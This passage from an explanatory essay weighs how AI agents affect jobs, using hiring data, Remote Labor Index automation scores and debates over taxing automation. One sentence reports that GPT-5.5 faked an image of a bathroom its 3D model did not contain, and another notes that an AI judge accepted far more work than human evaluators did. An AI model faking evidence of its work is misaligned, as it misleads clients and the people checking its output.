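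The figures for accounts staff are closest to Mara's case. Between December 2025 and May 2026, invoices processed per employee rose by a factor of 1.4, while code contributions per engineer rose by a factor of about 5.1. After a 1.4-fold increase, a company with a fixed number of invoices would need 29% fewer people to process them, but a growing company might only hire more slowly.

The effects might appear early among freelancers, because clients can change what they buy from one project to the next. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. These projects are some evidence of new tasks, but their larger budgets don't show that freelancers as a group earn more.

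Slower hiring of young people is the most plausible effect so far, because payroll records, job-finding rates and managers' accounts all support it. The evidence for widespread layoffs or lower wages is much weaker. The best studies mostly cover chatbots, so they can't establish how agents will affect jobs and wages.

### How many whole projects agents can finish

The Remote Labor Index, the test on which Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, comes closer to measuring whether an agent could replace a worker than tests of separate tasks do. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and had a median price of $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client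 would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent when the test came out | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Fable 5 still has the highest published score, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best agents today would probably do better. Scores rose from 4.2% to 15.8% in less than eight months, partly because of better software around the models, including a second agent that criticised the first one's work.

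An automation rate of 15.8% doesn't mean that clients could dispense with 15.8% of freelancers, because somebody has to check which projects have passed, and this is hard to automate. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI judge do it, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.3%. In one case GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not contain. Using AI may also not save money. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, so each acceptable result would cost up to about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancer. Most projects cost less than the limit, though, and prices are falling.

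The score also understates what agents contribute, because a nearly finished project counts as a failure. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded each part of agents' work on Epoch AI's tasks. The leading models averaged 65%, though no model has met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Work that is about two thirds right can still save a person time, and the effect on jobs then depends on demand, as with any partial automation.

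Even a score of 100% on the Remote Labor Index would leave part of many jobs untested, because the index excludes projects that require talking to clients, physical work or months of follow-up. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that high scores on such tests don't imply that AI could replace a whole profession, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. The tasks come with a brief that explains what the client wants, whereas nobody has written one for Mara's three-word request.

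### Should governments steer AI towards helping workers?

Some economists think society can influence which jobs survive by changing what developers build. In his essay *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who automates every task people did at the time. Pots and tunics would be almost free, but nobody would have a vaccine or an aeroplane, because most progress comes from doing new things. He also argues that people who remain necessary can bargain for a share of what they help produce, while people whom machines can replace lose income and political influence.

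Firms may not choose the technology that is best for society, because they don't bear the losses of the workers they replace. Taxes may add to the problem. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the US taxed labour at 25% or more and software and equipment at about 5%. Suppose a step costs $10 before tax if a person does it and $11 if an agent does. With taxes of 25% and 5%, the firm pays $12.50 for the person and $11.55 for the agent, so it automates the step even though the agent uses more resources.

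In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson propose equalising these taxes, funding research on tools that complement workers, limiting surveillance at work and giving the government its own AI expertise. Their aim fits many workers' stated wish to hand over tedious tasks and keep the rest of their work.

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb object that automating one person's task often augments somebody else. Satellite navigation automated the knowledge that London taxi drivers spent years acquiring, and let many people without it drive for a living. A rule against automating experts' work would have protected the taxi drivers at the expense of these new drivers. It is also hard to tell in advance whether a tool will augment workers or replace them. For example, an agent that drafts complaint letters augments Mara if she sends more of them, but replaces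 a colleague if she doesn't.

A policy that saved jobs by keeping the price of a service at 100 when it could be 64 would make every customer pay for those jobs, including customers poorer than the workers it protected. A country that slowed automation while others did not might also lose the work to them.

These objections apply most strongly to having officials approve or reject particular tools, and less to equal taxes, which don't require anyone to guess what a tool will do. But equal taxes would change who does the work only where people and agents cost nearly the same. Mara costs $3 per invoice and the agent $0.10, so no plausible tax change would return the matching invoices to her. Costs are closer for so-so technologies, which displace people but save little, so equal taxes would at least discourage the automation that harms workers most relative to what it saves.

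Companies may also have their own reasons to complement workers. In Anthropic's interviews, most of the gains people described came from producing more rather than spending less, and the most valuable uses usually involved changing people's roles. Some companies gave one person responsibility for a whole process, for example by having programmers help design the product and talk to customers. But those companies mostly hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, so jobs can improve for current staff while there are fewer openings for everyone else.

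The main alternative to steering is to let automation proceed and share the proceeds. In the extreme scenario for 2030, the economists considered transfers worth about 9% of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined, and noted that transfers on that scale would be unprecedented. Brynjolfsson's worry about bargaining power applies here, because people who live on transfers depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the government. Steering avoids that dependence only while people can still do some work better or more cheaply than agents. If agents came to do nearly all work, transfers or broad ownership of capital would have to replace most wages.
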